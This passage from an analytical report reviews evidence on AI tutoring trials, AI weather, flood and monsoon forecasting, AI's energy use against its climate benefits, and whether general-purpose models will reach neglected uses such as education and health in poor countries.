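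Students who began with better maths skills gained more. If the trend held across the whole range, a student one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one standard deviation below it only 0.06 SD. Google's team suspects that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold weaker students back. In Rajasthan, by contrast, weak and strong students gained about equally from Mindspark, which set the level of the material for them.

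Some developers have a human tutor check each of the model's replies before sending it to a student. In a trial at five British secondary schools, tutors did this with replies drafted by LearnLM, a model Google adapted for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), a tutoring company, report that students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic after this help, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 students, and the researchers call it exploratory.

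Tutor CoPilot, from researchers at Stanford University, suggests three replies that tutors can edit or ignore. FutureEd's *Research Notes* describes a trial with 1,000 American elementary school students in spring 2024. Students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to nine points with lower-rated and less experienced tutors. FutureEd also reports that tutors with CoPilot more often asked students to explain their thinking, while the others relied more on general encouragement. The British and American trials both compared AI with human tutoring, a much stronger alternative than no extra lessons. However, they measured success on the next topic or the current one, not months later.

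### The larger trials of 2026

The longest trial of a chatbot tutor in ordinary schools had the smallest effect. It tested Khanmigo, which the American non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023 after early access to GPT-4. Khanmigo offers hints and questions but not answers. Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. In the other grades, students who were behind had their usual sessions, often with different practice software.

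The programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD a year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year. Students who stayed in the remedial sessions for all of that year gained an estimated 0.14 SD. The programme cost $15 per student a year, because the schools were already paying for staff and time.

Khanmigo itself probably contributed little. In the second year, an hour of practice added about 0.008 SD, within the range of roughly 0.005 to 0.009 that other researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students'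 use of it didn't detectably change.

University students gained more in a trial where instructors designed the tools. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. They randomly chose which classes would start using AI at once and which would wait a term. Some instructors built simulated companies for students to question, and others built tutors that asked for an attempt before helping. On exams without AI, usually supervised and on paper, the gain was 0.26 standard deviations averaged over classes and 0.32 averaged over students.

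The estimate is uncertain here too, ranging from 0.02 to 0.51 SD for the class average. The instructors had also spent time redesigning their courses, which might have helped even without AI. The trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of tool worked best. The paper presents its result as contradicting earlier negative findings, but the result fits the Turkish experiment quite well, since most of these instructors also made students try a problem before getting the answer.

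Adults preparing for an exam may be the easiest students for a chatbot to teach. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) of the company Handshake AI compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people who practised questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. One AI tutor matched the human tutors and cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the humans. These results do not show whether the gains last for months.

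### How much the model contributes

The table compares the trials that reported their main results in SD.

| Tool and place | Duration | Alternative | Test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor, US high schools | One year | Usual algebra course | Standard algebra test | 0.20 (second year) |
| Mindspark, Delhi | 4.5 months | No extra lessons | Independent maths test | 0.37 |
| Mindspark, Rajasthan | 18 months | Usual lessons | Independent maths test | 0.22 |
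| Adaptive exercises, Taipei | 5 months | Fixed exercises, same chatbot | Written Python exam | 0.15 |
| Copilot, Nigeria | 6 weeks | No extra lessons | English test based on the curriculum | 0.24 |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Usual maths lessons | Maths test based on the curriculum | 0.26 |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Two years | Usual remedial sessions | District's regular maths test | 0.06–0.08 a year |
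| Instructors' own tools, universities | One term | Same courses without the tools | Course exams without AI | 0.26–0.32 |

The results in the last column depend on how each trial was run as well as on the product, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the products. Mindspark's effect in maths fell from 0.37 to 0.22 SD when it replaced lessons instead of adding to them, even though the second trial lasted four times as long. Measured effects are also larger where ordinary teaching is weak and when the test closely follows what the tool taught. Khanmigo's trial had the most demanding comparison in the table, since many students in the other grades also had small groups and practice software.

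Time on task explains some of the differences. Classes in Sierra Leone spent about 15 hours with Gemini in roughly two months, while students in Tennessee practised for about 11 hours in the whole second year. The gain per hour was also about twice as large in Sierra Leone, at 0.016 SD, but the schools are too different to tell how much of that difference was due to Gemini.

Supervision largely determines how many hours students put in. In the third year in Rajasthan, each lab assistant had to cover three or four schools instead of one, so fewer adults were there to get students started, and use of Mindspark fell by about half. It recovered after the implementers saw the figures and worked with the schools, but the year's total was still about 15% lower. The learning gain per hour of use didn't measurably change.

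Combining human tutors with software can also save money. In six high schools in Chicago and New York, students who alternated between tutors and software did as well in algebra as students with a human tutor every day, at $2,000 per student instead of $3,000, according to The Hechinger Report.

There is some evidence that the language model matters too. Northcutt and colleagues found clear differences between AI tutors in planning lessons, creating problems and talking with students. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that students must get three answers in a row right before moving on. The rule alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Adding AI help brought small gains that were only marginally significant.

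None of these trials varied the model, the teaching design and the supervision separately, so they can't show what percentage of the effect came from each. The three also depend on one another, since even an excellent tutor doesn't help students who never use it. But the trials that held the model constant found that design alone could determine whether a chatbot did harm, as in Turkey, or add 0.15 SD, as in Taipei. In Tennessee, a capable model made no visible difference when it was added to an existing practice program and answered only when students asked questions. For school students at present, design and supervision therefore seem to limit learning more than the quality of the model does. The model is probably the greater limit for adults who are already motivated.

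### Why education attracts little investment

If most of the work is in teaching design and supervision, a software company can charge for only a small part of what makes its product succeed. This helps explain why educational technology got just $1.44 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and has a neglect ratio of only 0.1 to 0.2.

A company that spent $25 million on a specialised tutor and sold it at the $2 a year assumed for Mindspark would need to sell 12.5 million yearly licences to recover that sum, before paying for any support or sales staff. The version of Mindspark for public schools has reached over 250,000 students, who would bring in about $500,000 a year at that price. At Khanmigo's $15 a year, the company would still need to sell almost 1.7 million yearly licences.

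The customer for tutoring software is usually a government. A ministry or school district has to find money in an annual budget, run a tender, check privacy rules and persuade teachers, and a change of government or superintendent can undo the sale. A start-up can run out of money while it waits. The United States alone has about 13,000 school districts, most of which buy separately. Selling to a ministry that covers a whole country would be quicker in principle, but governments in the poorest countries, where the need is greatest, spend only tens of dollars per child a year on education. Even the $25 per student of Rajasthan's cheapest year would take a large part of that budget.

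Good evidence could help a company win these customers, but it comes slowly. The Cognitive Tutor study took six years and cost $6 million in public money. A school that had judged the program after one year would have seen no benefit and might have cancelled it. Language models change much faster. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial in Sierra Leone, so even that short trial tested two models. A company therefore has trouble proving that an excellent product works, and can sell a poor one for years before anybody finds out.

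Schools may also have priorities other than helping students catch up, which is what the software does best. Nearly all the teachers in Rajasthan found Mindspark useful, but mainly for improving students' understanding rather than their exam results. Parents and officials who judge schools by exams have little reason to pay for a program that teaches eighth-graders the fourth-grade maths they missed.

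De Simone and colleagues chose Copilot partly because it was free and needed no bank of exercises, whereas older adaptive programs rely on thousands of prepared questions and often charge for each student. Free chatbots help ministries with little money, but they add to the difficulty for investors in specialised tutors, which have to compete with a free product. Schools spend about as much on computers, teacher training and supervision with either.

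Part of the shortfall is temporary. Investment in educational technology of every kind soared when the pandemic closed schools, peaked in 2021 and then fell steeply, so the 2025 figure partly reflects investors' disappointment with that boom. But the boom didn't change who buys for public schools or how they buy. Educational Initiatives' after-school centres proved too expensive to expand, and it then developed the public-school version of Mindspark with money from the Global Innovation Fund, which supports projects in poor countries.

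## Climate: weather, flood and farm forecasts from specialised models

People who benefit from weather forecasts rarely pay for them directly. Specialised AI for weather forecasting has still advanced quickly, largely because public agencies had already spent decades collecting and organising the data needed to train neural networks.

### How an AI weather model works

A traditional forecast comes from a physics model, a program that divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The best-known physics model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and contains few or none of the physics equations.

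Most developers train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. Stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF ran a physics model over past decades and kept correcting it with the available observations. The result, known as a reanalysis, is a complete hourly estimate of the atmosphere, even for places where nobody was measuring.

The usual grid has a point every quarter of a degree, which makes 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points. At each point, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2 predicts six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 heights and another six at the surface, so a single state of the atmosphere contains about 87 million numbers.

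ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), makes a forecast in five steps:

1. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.
2. It condenses both onto a coarser internal grid of 40,320 points.
3. It passes information between those points through 16 layers of a neural network.
4. It converts the result back to the full grid, as a prediction for six hours ahead.
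5. It treats this prediction as the new present and starts again. Forty rounds give a ten-day forecast.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to make six-hour predictions from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, over 260,000 parameter updates. Errors in one six-hour prediction carry over into the next, so in the second stage the team trained the model to continue from its own predictions for up to 12 steps, or three days. For this stage they switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analyses, because live forecasts start from those.

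### Cost and accuracy

Training a specialised weather model takes far less computing than training a leading chatbot, and each forecast takes minutes on one chip. The table covers AIFS Single, which gives one forecast at a time, and WeatherNext 2 and FourCastNet 3, which each produce many possible forecasts. WeatherNext 2 uses four separately trained models. FourCastNet 3 comes from the chip company Nvidia and its research partners.

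| System | Parameters | Chip-hours of training | Time for one forecast on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single (version 1.1) | – | About 4,600 | 10 days ahead in 2.5 minutes |
| WeatherNext 2 | 4 × 180 million | About 47,000 | 15 days ahead in under 1 minute |
| FourCastNet 3 | 711 million | About 90,000 | 15 days ahead in 1 minute |

The AIFS training figure assumes 64 chips running for three days. The chips differ between systems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training of FourCastNet 3 would cost about $180,000, though staff and failed experiments would add a lot. A leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

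The physics model needs about an hour on 96 processors for a 15-day forecast, according to Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) in *FourCastNet 3*. They report that their model is about 60 times faster, but note that the hardware and resolution differ. The difference in resolution matters a lot because the physics model has a grid spacing of 9 km, against nearly 30 km for FourCastNet 3, and so calculates roughly ten times as many points at each height. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of forecasts for renewable energy in the Alps, reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems.

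AIFS is also more accurate on most measures. Moldovan and colleagues found that its medium-range forecasts for the northern hemisphere in 2023 gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time over those of IFS, the physics model, so a six-day AIFS forecast was about as accurate as a five- or five-and-a-half-day IFS forecast. ECMWF developed both systems, so it has little reason to understate the accuracy of its physics model.

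ECMWF's second AI system, AIFS ENS, produces an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts showing the range of likely weather. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, with the clearest gains in the upper air. The physics-based ensemble was still better at predicting wind 10 metres above the ground.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares the method behind WeatherNext 2, a functional generative network, with Google's previous model, GenCast. The new method was better on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast time tested, by 6.5% on average. Stanford HAI lists this as a "99.9% improvement", which confuses how often the model was better with how much better it was.

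The gains are larger for tropical cyclones, which have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day could let a coastal district finish an evacuation it would otherwise have to abandon halfway.

### Why extremes are harder

AIFS Single predicts moderate rain, between 1 and 10 mm, better than the physics model does, but it does worse above 10 mm, where it forecasts too few events. This is partly because its coarser grid averages a cloudburst over a large area, and partly because of how developers score errors in training.

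Suppose a storm will bring a village either 100 mm of rain or none, with equal probability. AIFS Single's training penalises the square of the error:

always forecasting 50 mm: 50² = 2,500

always forecasting 100 mm: (0² + 100²) ÷ 2 = 5,000

Training therefore favours a forecast of 50 mm, an amount that will never fall. Nobody in the village gets a warning of 100 mm.

Developers of ensembles avoid this by scoring several forecasts together. With two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and actual rainfall y, the score that Alet and colleagues use in training is:

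(|x₁ – y| + |x₂ – y|) ÷ 2 – |x₁ – x₂| ÷ 2

A lower score is better. Two forecasts of 50 mm always score 50. If the model draws each forecast independently, choosing 0 or 100 mm with equal probability, the first term averages 50 and the second averages 25, so the score averages 25. The model now scores better by showing both possibilities. AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 use versions of the same score.

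This reduces the blurring but doesn't solve the problem of extremes. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS more so. However, AIFS Single predicted a record snowfall on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics model, although its training data contained nothing closely comparable. An AI model can evidently predict some events unlike those in its training data, but a few cases chosen by the developers can't show how often.

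Rain has been a weak point in testing as well. FourCastNet 3 does not predict it yet. Alet and colleagues left rain out of their main results because they did not trust the data available for checking it. Reanalysis is least reliable where observations are few, so a model can score well against it and still disagree with the rain gauges. *MAUSAM* (2025) therefore assesses AI models of the South Asian monsoon with a focus on observations.

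Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, addresses some of these weaknesses. Released in August 2026, it takes in live satellite images, starts a new forecast every hour and trains directly on weather-station measurements, according to Google. Its resolution is as fine as 5 km. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) reports the company's claim that rain forecasts a day or more ahead are up to 50% more accurate. That is the best case, so farmers and flood forecasters need to know the gain for heavy rain in their own region.

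### Forecasting floods on rivers without gauges

Flood forecasters traditionally tune a hydrological model to each river, which requires years of measurements from a gauge. Many rivers in poor countries have no gauge. A neural network trained on many other rivers can learn how rain, snow, slope and soil affect the flow, then use those relationships to predict the flow of rivers without gauges.

Shared data made this possible. CAMELS, a public American dataset, describes the terrain, climate, soil and flow of 671 river basins in a standard format. Stanford HAI reports that long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) trained on hundreds of these basins together have consistently outperformed models based on physical processes. LSTMs process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary, which suits rivers because today's flow may depend on snow that fell months ago.

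Nearing and colleagues at Google extended the approach to the whole world in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), using records from 5,680 gauges. To simulate rivers without gauges, they left some gauges out of training, predicted the flow at those places and compared the predictions with the measurements. They repeated this with different groups of gauges, and also tested the model on years excluded from training.

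The leading public flood forecasting system is the Global Flood Awareness System, run by the European Union's Copernicus programme. The AI model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as that system's same-day estimates, or better. The model also predicted floods expected once in five years about as accurately as the public system predicted those expected every year. The second result matters because rarer floods do more damage and give a model fewer examples to learn from.

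The test is well designed, but it can't cover rivers without gauges, because there are no measurements to check the forecasts against. Gauged rivers are more common in rich countries, so the model may do worse elsewhere. The model also forecasts how much water a river will carry, but a family needs to know whether the water will reach its house, which depends on local banks, roads and drains.

Google publishes the forecasts for free, and they already covered more than 80 countries when the paper appeared. The service earns almost nothing, so a specialist company would have had no reason to build it. Google could fund it from its other businesses, so the service depends on Google's willingness to keep paying for it.

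### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers sow when the monsoon arrives, but if a dry spell follows the first rains, the seedlings die and the farmers have to buy seed again. Farmers who wait too long lose part of the growing season.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, in five languages. The forecasts combined AIFS, Google's NeuralGCM (a hybrid of a physics model and neural networks) and 125 years of Indian rainfall records. They gave probabilities for the weeks up to about a month ahead.

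Probabilities are more useful than a single date because farmers have different amounts to lose. Suppose that waiting a week costs a farmer $15 in lost harvest, while sowing just before a dry spell costs $60 in seed and labour. The farmer should wait if the probability of a dry spell is above 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. A neighbour with cheaper seed might lose only $30, and should wait only if the probability is above 50%. If the forecast probability is 40%, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should sow. Alet and colleagues value forecasts of extreme weather in the same way, by comparing the cost of preparing with the loss from being unprepared.

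The monsoon reached southern India early in 2025, then stopped advancing for about three weeks. The forecasts had predicted the pause, which farmers needed to know after hearing reports of early rain further south. One good season is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. They covered many districts, but the same weather pattern affected most of them, so successes in different districts are not independent.

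The ministry surveyed farmers by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and between 31% and 52% said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. The survey had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate how much they used a free service when a government caller asks. The survey also doesn't show whether the changes raised farmers' incomes.

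An earlier experiment gives better evidence that farmers act on such forecasts. For *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast or not. Farmers planted less land when they learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected. Those who received good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. The forecast did not come from an AI model, so the experiment supports the value of accurate long-range forecasts in general, not of any particular method.

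If the messages were worth only $1 to each farmer, they would be worth $38 million a year. No company could easily collect that from people who farm a hectare or two, and a farmer who paid could pass the forecast on to the whole village. The programme worked without revenue because others had already paid most of the costs. ECMWF and Google had trained the weather models, India's weather service had kept the rainfall records, and the ministry already had the farmers' telephone numbers. The remaining cost was mostly for adaptation, which meant combining the models, testing them on past monsoons and writing messages that farmers could understand.

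### Where data is missing

AI has made much less progress in agriculture than in weather forecasting. Stanford HAI attributes this to a shortage of shared benchmark datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether a method tested on, say, maize in Iowa is better than one tested on rice in Bihar. Researchers have still had promising results combining neural networks with scientific knowledge, for example to estimate how much carbon farmland absorbs and releases.

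Farm data also accumulates slowly. An hourly reanalysis adds 8,760 estimates of the state of the global atmosphere every year, while a field produces one to three harvests. Someone has to record what the farmer planted, when, and how much it yielded, and many of the farmers who most need help keep no written records. Satellite images can cover every field in a country, but they may not show whether a crop failed because of pests or drought.

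Carbon measurements show that public networks can close such gaps. FLUXNET2015 combines data from 212 sites around the world that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide, water and energy between the land and the air. The European network ICOS has more than 140 stations in 12 countries, and AmeriFlux has more than 260 sites in the Americas. Researchers have also made versions of the river dataset CAMELS for Britain, Australia, Chile and Brazil, but Stanford HAI's list of these regional datasets includes no African country.

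Projecting the climate decades ahead is a different problem from forecasting the weather, and more historical data can't fully solve it. An AI model learns patterns from conditions that have already occurred, but in 2080 the atmosphere will contain more carbon dioxide and the oceans will be warmer than in any year of the ERA5 record. Weather forecasters can also check each prediction a day later and find thousands of mistakes in a year, while a projection for 2080 can't be checked until then.

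Physics models have a stronger basis for projecting a warmer climate because the laws of motion and heat will still hold, although scientists must approximate clouds and other small-scale processes. AI can help by emulating a physics model, which means learning to reproduce its results with far less computation. Nvidia's Climate in a Bottle produces global maps with a spacing of 5 km and captures variations from the time of day to the season. Such an emulator could give a city more detail about heat or rain, but it also reproduces the errors in the data it learned from and can't supply evidence about a warmer world that those data lack.

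### Satellite images and simple models

Crop maps, forest surveys and flood maps depend on satellite images. Rolnick and colleagues report that random forests, a simple tree-based method, work better on many remote-sensing problems than vision transformers, the large neural networks that many computer vision researchers favour. They present this as common experience and cite no head-to-head comparison, so it is a reason to test a simple model first but does not prove that the simple model will perform better.

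Satellites often record infrared or radar signals as well as red, green and blue, and a network trained on everyday photographs has no inputs for those extra measurements. A random forest can use them directly. It can also learn from a few hundred labelled fields and needs little computing power.

Larger models may, however, take over part of this work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth turns satellite and other geographic data into a short list of numbers for each place, which a small classifier can use to map crops or forests. According to Stanford HAI, it outperforms earlier ways of summarising such data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has released a similar model, OlmoEarth, with a platform for charities. As with retinal photographs, someone still has to supply labelled examples for the classifier.

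### AI forecasts depend on public observations

AI weather models need little computing power to run, partly because a separate system does the computationally heavy work of estimating current conditions, which a forecast starts from. ECMWF starts AIFS ENS from the IFS's estimate, which combines a physics model with millions of observations. AIFS ENS never uses those observations directly, even in training.

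ECMWF's upgrade to its physics system in May 2026 showed how strong this dependence is. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests before the upgrade, the first version of AIFS made errors in temperature near the ground that were up to 20% larger when it started from the new system's estimates. Engineers had to train AIFS further on examples from the new system and launch the AIFS and physics upgrades on the same day. AIFS has therefore not made the physics model redundant, and ECMWF continues to run both.

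Some of the observations are at risk. In 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff after federal job cuts, reduced or suspended weather-balloon launches at several sites. The White House's 2026 budget request also proposed closing the research office of its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Losing a few launches might do little harm, because satellites and aircraft measure some of the same things. A long gap would harm AI more than it would a single day's forecast, because future models will train on today's records and missing observations can't be collected later.

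Models such as WeatherNext 3, which take in satellite images directly, may come to depend less on physics models, but they will need satellites and weather stations just as much as before. A company can build a better forecasting model in a few months, but it can't easily replace a global observing network that many governments share.

### AI's energy use against its climate benefits

General-purpose AI uses far more energy than the forecasting models in this section. Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. FourCastNet 3 took about 90,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including cooling, and each megawatt-hour caused 0.4 tons of emissions, its training would have emitted about 36 tons, roughly 1/2,000 of Grok 4's total. Both figures are rough, but no plausible correction would bring them close.

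Stanford HAI put the combined power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York state. Running at full power all year, these centres would use 259 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of every kind used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 TWh in 2030.

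The IEA also estimated that data centres' electricity use causes 180 million tons of emissions a year, rising to 300 million in 2035 in its main scenario and 500 million if AI grew much faster. For comparison, it modelled a separate scenario in which industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, for instance to control machinery and heating more efficiently. This would cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tons in 2035, around 5% of the total from energy.

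On these figures, AI applications would need to achieve about 21% of their potential savings to offset data centres' emissions in the main scenario:

300 million ÷ 1.4 billion = 21%

In the high-growth scenario they would need 36%. The savings are less certain than the emissions. Data centres will cause emissions as soon as they run on fossil power, but the savings require thousands of factories, building owners and grid operators to install sensors, share data and change how they work. The IEA saw no momentum towards such wide adoption and warned that the effect could be marginal without it. The small amount of private investment in AI for energy management supports that caution.

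Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) also object, in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, that when a technology makes an activity cheaper, people may do more of it and cancel part of the saving. AI that cuts the cost of delivering parcels could lead people to order more of them, and AI that lowers the cost of finding oil would increase emissions without using much electricity itself. The size of these effects is uncertain, and a calculation that leaves them out will tend to overstate AI's benefits.

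The comparison also mixes different kinds of AI. A program that adjusts a factory's furnaces may be a small specialised model, so its savings can't justify the electricity a chatbot uses to write emails. Those savings could help justify the chatbot's electricity use if general models helped engineers build or install the furnace program sooner, but the IEA's totals don't isolate that contribution. Someone deciding whether to fund a particular climate tool can largely ignore the totals and compare the energy that tool uses with the energy it saves.

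For weather forecasting the comparison is favourable, but the advantage is smaller than the 1,000-fold efficiency figure suggests, because that figure compares one AI forecast with one conventional forecast. ECMWF still runs its physics model, which AIFS needs for its starting conditions, and forecasts that take little computing encourage meteorologists to run larger ensembles. Most of the benefit so far has been better warnings rather than lower electricity bills.

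## Whether general models will serve neglected uses anyway

Tools for tuberculosis, remedial maths and flood warnings have all depended on funders willing to pay for products that earn little. Better general models might remove the need for such funders. If these models solve medical, educational and climate problems as a by-product, low spending on dedicated tools today will do little lasting harm.

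### The case for general intelligence first

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long described its plan as first solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. He still holds that view, telling the investor Reid Hoffman in an interview that the goal of AI research was to advance science, medicine and human health, according to 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a summary on the Chinese portal Sina. An earlier Sina article about one of his talks, 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), highlights a prediction that almost everyone will have access to the most advanced technology within ten years.

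Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets out the argument in more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He considers the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much the extra intelligence would speed up each kind of work given other limits, including the pace of experiments, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, physical laws, and human constraints such as regulation and habit.

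Amodei thinks intelligence matters most in biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing, which come roughly once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill counts for more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, and doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. Patients with neglected diseases would benefit even if nobody had them in mind, because a new way of editing genes or designing vaccines works for many diseases.

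He is less confident about poverty. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Income would rise from his starting figure of about $2,000 to $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full ten. He stresses that this won't happen by default and calls for a huge effort by charities, companies and governments.

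Amodei's later essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, is a 20,000-word warning about the dangers of AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. This doesn't mean he has changed his mind about the benefits. In the earlier essay he said he talks mostly about risks because he believes powerful market forces will deliver many, though not all, of the benefits anyway. That belief is hardest to apply to neglected uses, since weak market demand is a large part of why they are neglected.

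### What AI has delivered so far

One of Amodei's criteria for powerful AI was the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. AI systems did this in 2026, and solved some famous open problems. Stanford HAI also reports that leading models outperform human chemists on average on the ChemBench benchmark. However, few of Amodei's limits apply to mathematics, because a proof needs no patients or field measurements and a computer can check it. The mathematical results are strong evidence that general models can reason well about hard problems, but weaker evidence that they will soon help a clinic.

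AlphaFold, the protein model that is Hassabis's best-known scientific success, is specialised. Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain, though he sees it as proof of what AI can do in biology. It is still an example of spillover, because a laboratory pursuing general intelligence had the money and people to build it, but someone there had to choose to work on proteins.

General models already give many people something they value. More than a billion people use AI, often for free. Stanford HAI cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked 2,000 Americans in early 2026 how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. This measures consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The yearly total follows from the number of users and their average answer:

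115 million users × $125 × 12 months = about $172 billion

The total had been $112 billion a year earlier. The median answer was only $11.40 a month. If everyone had given that answer, the total would have been about $16 billion, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Measuring value in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. A lawyer might want $1,000 to go without a chatbot for a month and a farm worker $5, even if the farm worker had nobody else to ask about a sick child. The study finds a large benefit to Americans but doesn't measure how much of it goes to the people with the greatest need.

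### Access and language

A general model can help only people who have access to it. Stanford HAI compares AI use across countries, based on usage data that Microsoft's software sends back to the company. Use rises strongly with income per head. In most rich countries, between 25% and 45% of people used AI in the second half of 2025, while rates were lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

The levels of use are uncertain: the American figure is 28.3% in Microsoft's data but 56% of adults in the surveys behind the consumer surplus estimate. The two methods evidently measure different things, so comparisons between countries are more informative than any single percentage. Income explains only part of the variation between countries. Use in the United Arab Emirates (64%) and Singapore (61%) is well above what their incomes would predict, while use in the United States and Denmark is below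 it. A poor country could perhaps also exceed its predicted level, but it would first need phones, electricity and affordable data.

Users also need a model that works in their language. In the Indic LLM Arena, where volunteers judge models in more than 20 Indian languages, general commercial models took the top places. GPT-5.2 led with 1,314 points, compared with 1,156 for Qwen3-Next-80B, a freely available model. If the ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, people would prefer GPT-5.2's answer to Qwen's about 71% of the time.

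LLM-X, a regional model from the company Arabic.ai, scored highest on a set of seven Arabic tests, with 0.86 against 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. But Arabic.ai had helped develop the evaluation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of Google's cheaper models, so the result is weak evidence that Arabic speakers need a separate model.

Dialects are harder, as a Slovenian test of common sense shows.

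| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Mistral and Llama could barely use the dialect, while GPT-5 kept most of its ability. GaMS-27B, a model built for Slovene, scored only 82.0% on the standard language, which suggests that a small national model cannot replace a strong general one.

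OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with stronger models, and the gap for the best models has probably narrowed further. It may last longer for the cheap or freely available models that a charity can afford to run for thousands of people. Some languages also have little digital text for models to learn from, or complex word forms that standard tools handle badly. Groups such as AI4Bharat in India and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia are therefore collecting their own data and building tests. Their work also helps developers of general models find and fix errors they would otherwise miss.

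### Testing and institutions

A model that is fluent in a patient's language can still give wrong advice, so someone has to test how often it does. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. General models also need testing, which is part of the adaptation cost that any developer or buyer must pay.

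Suppose a health ministry wants to know what share of cases of a disease a general model catches. If the true figure is 90%, the ministry needs about 140 confirmed cases to estimate it to within five percentage points. If 1% of people have the disease, staff would have to test about 14,000 people to find that many cases, unless hospitals already had suitable records. Once the ministry has the cases, it can cheaply test each new version of the model on them, provided no developer has used them for training. A donor who paid for such a collection would therefore help both general and specialised models.

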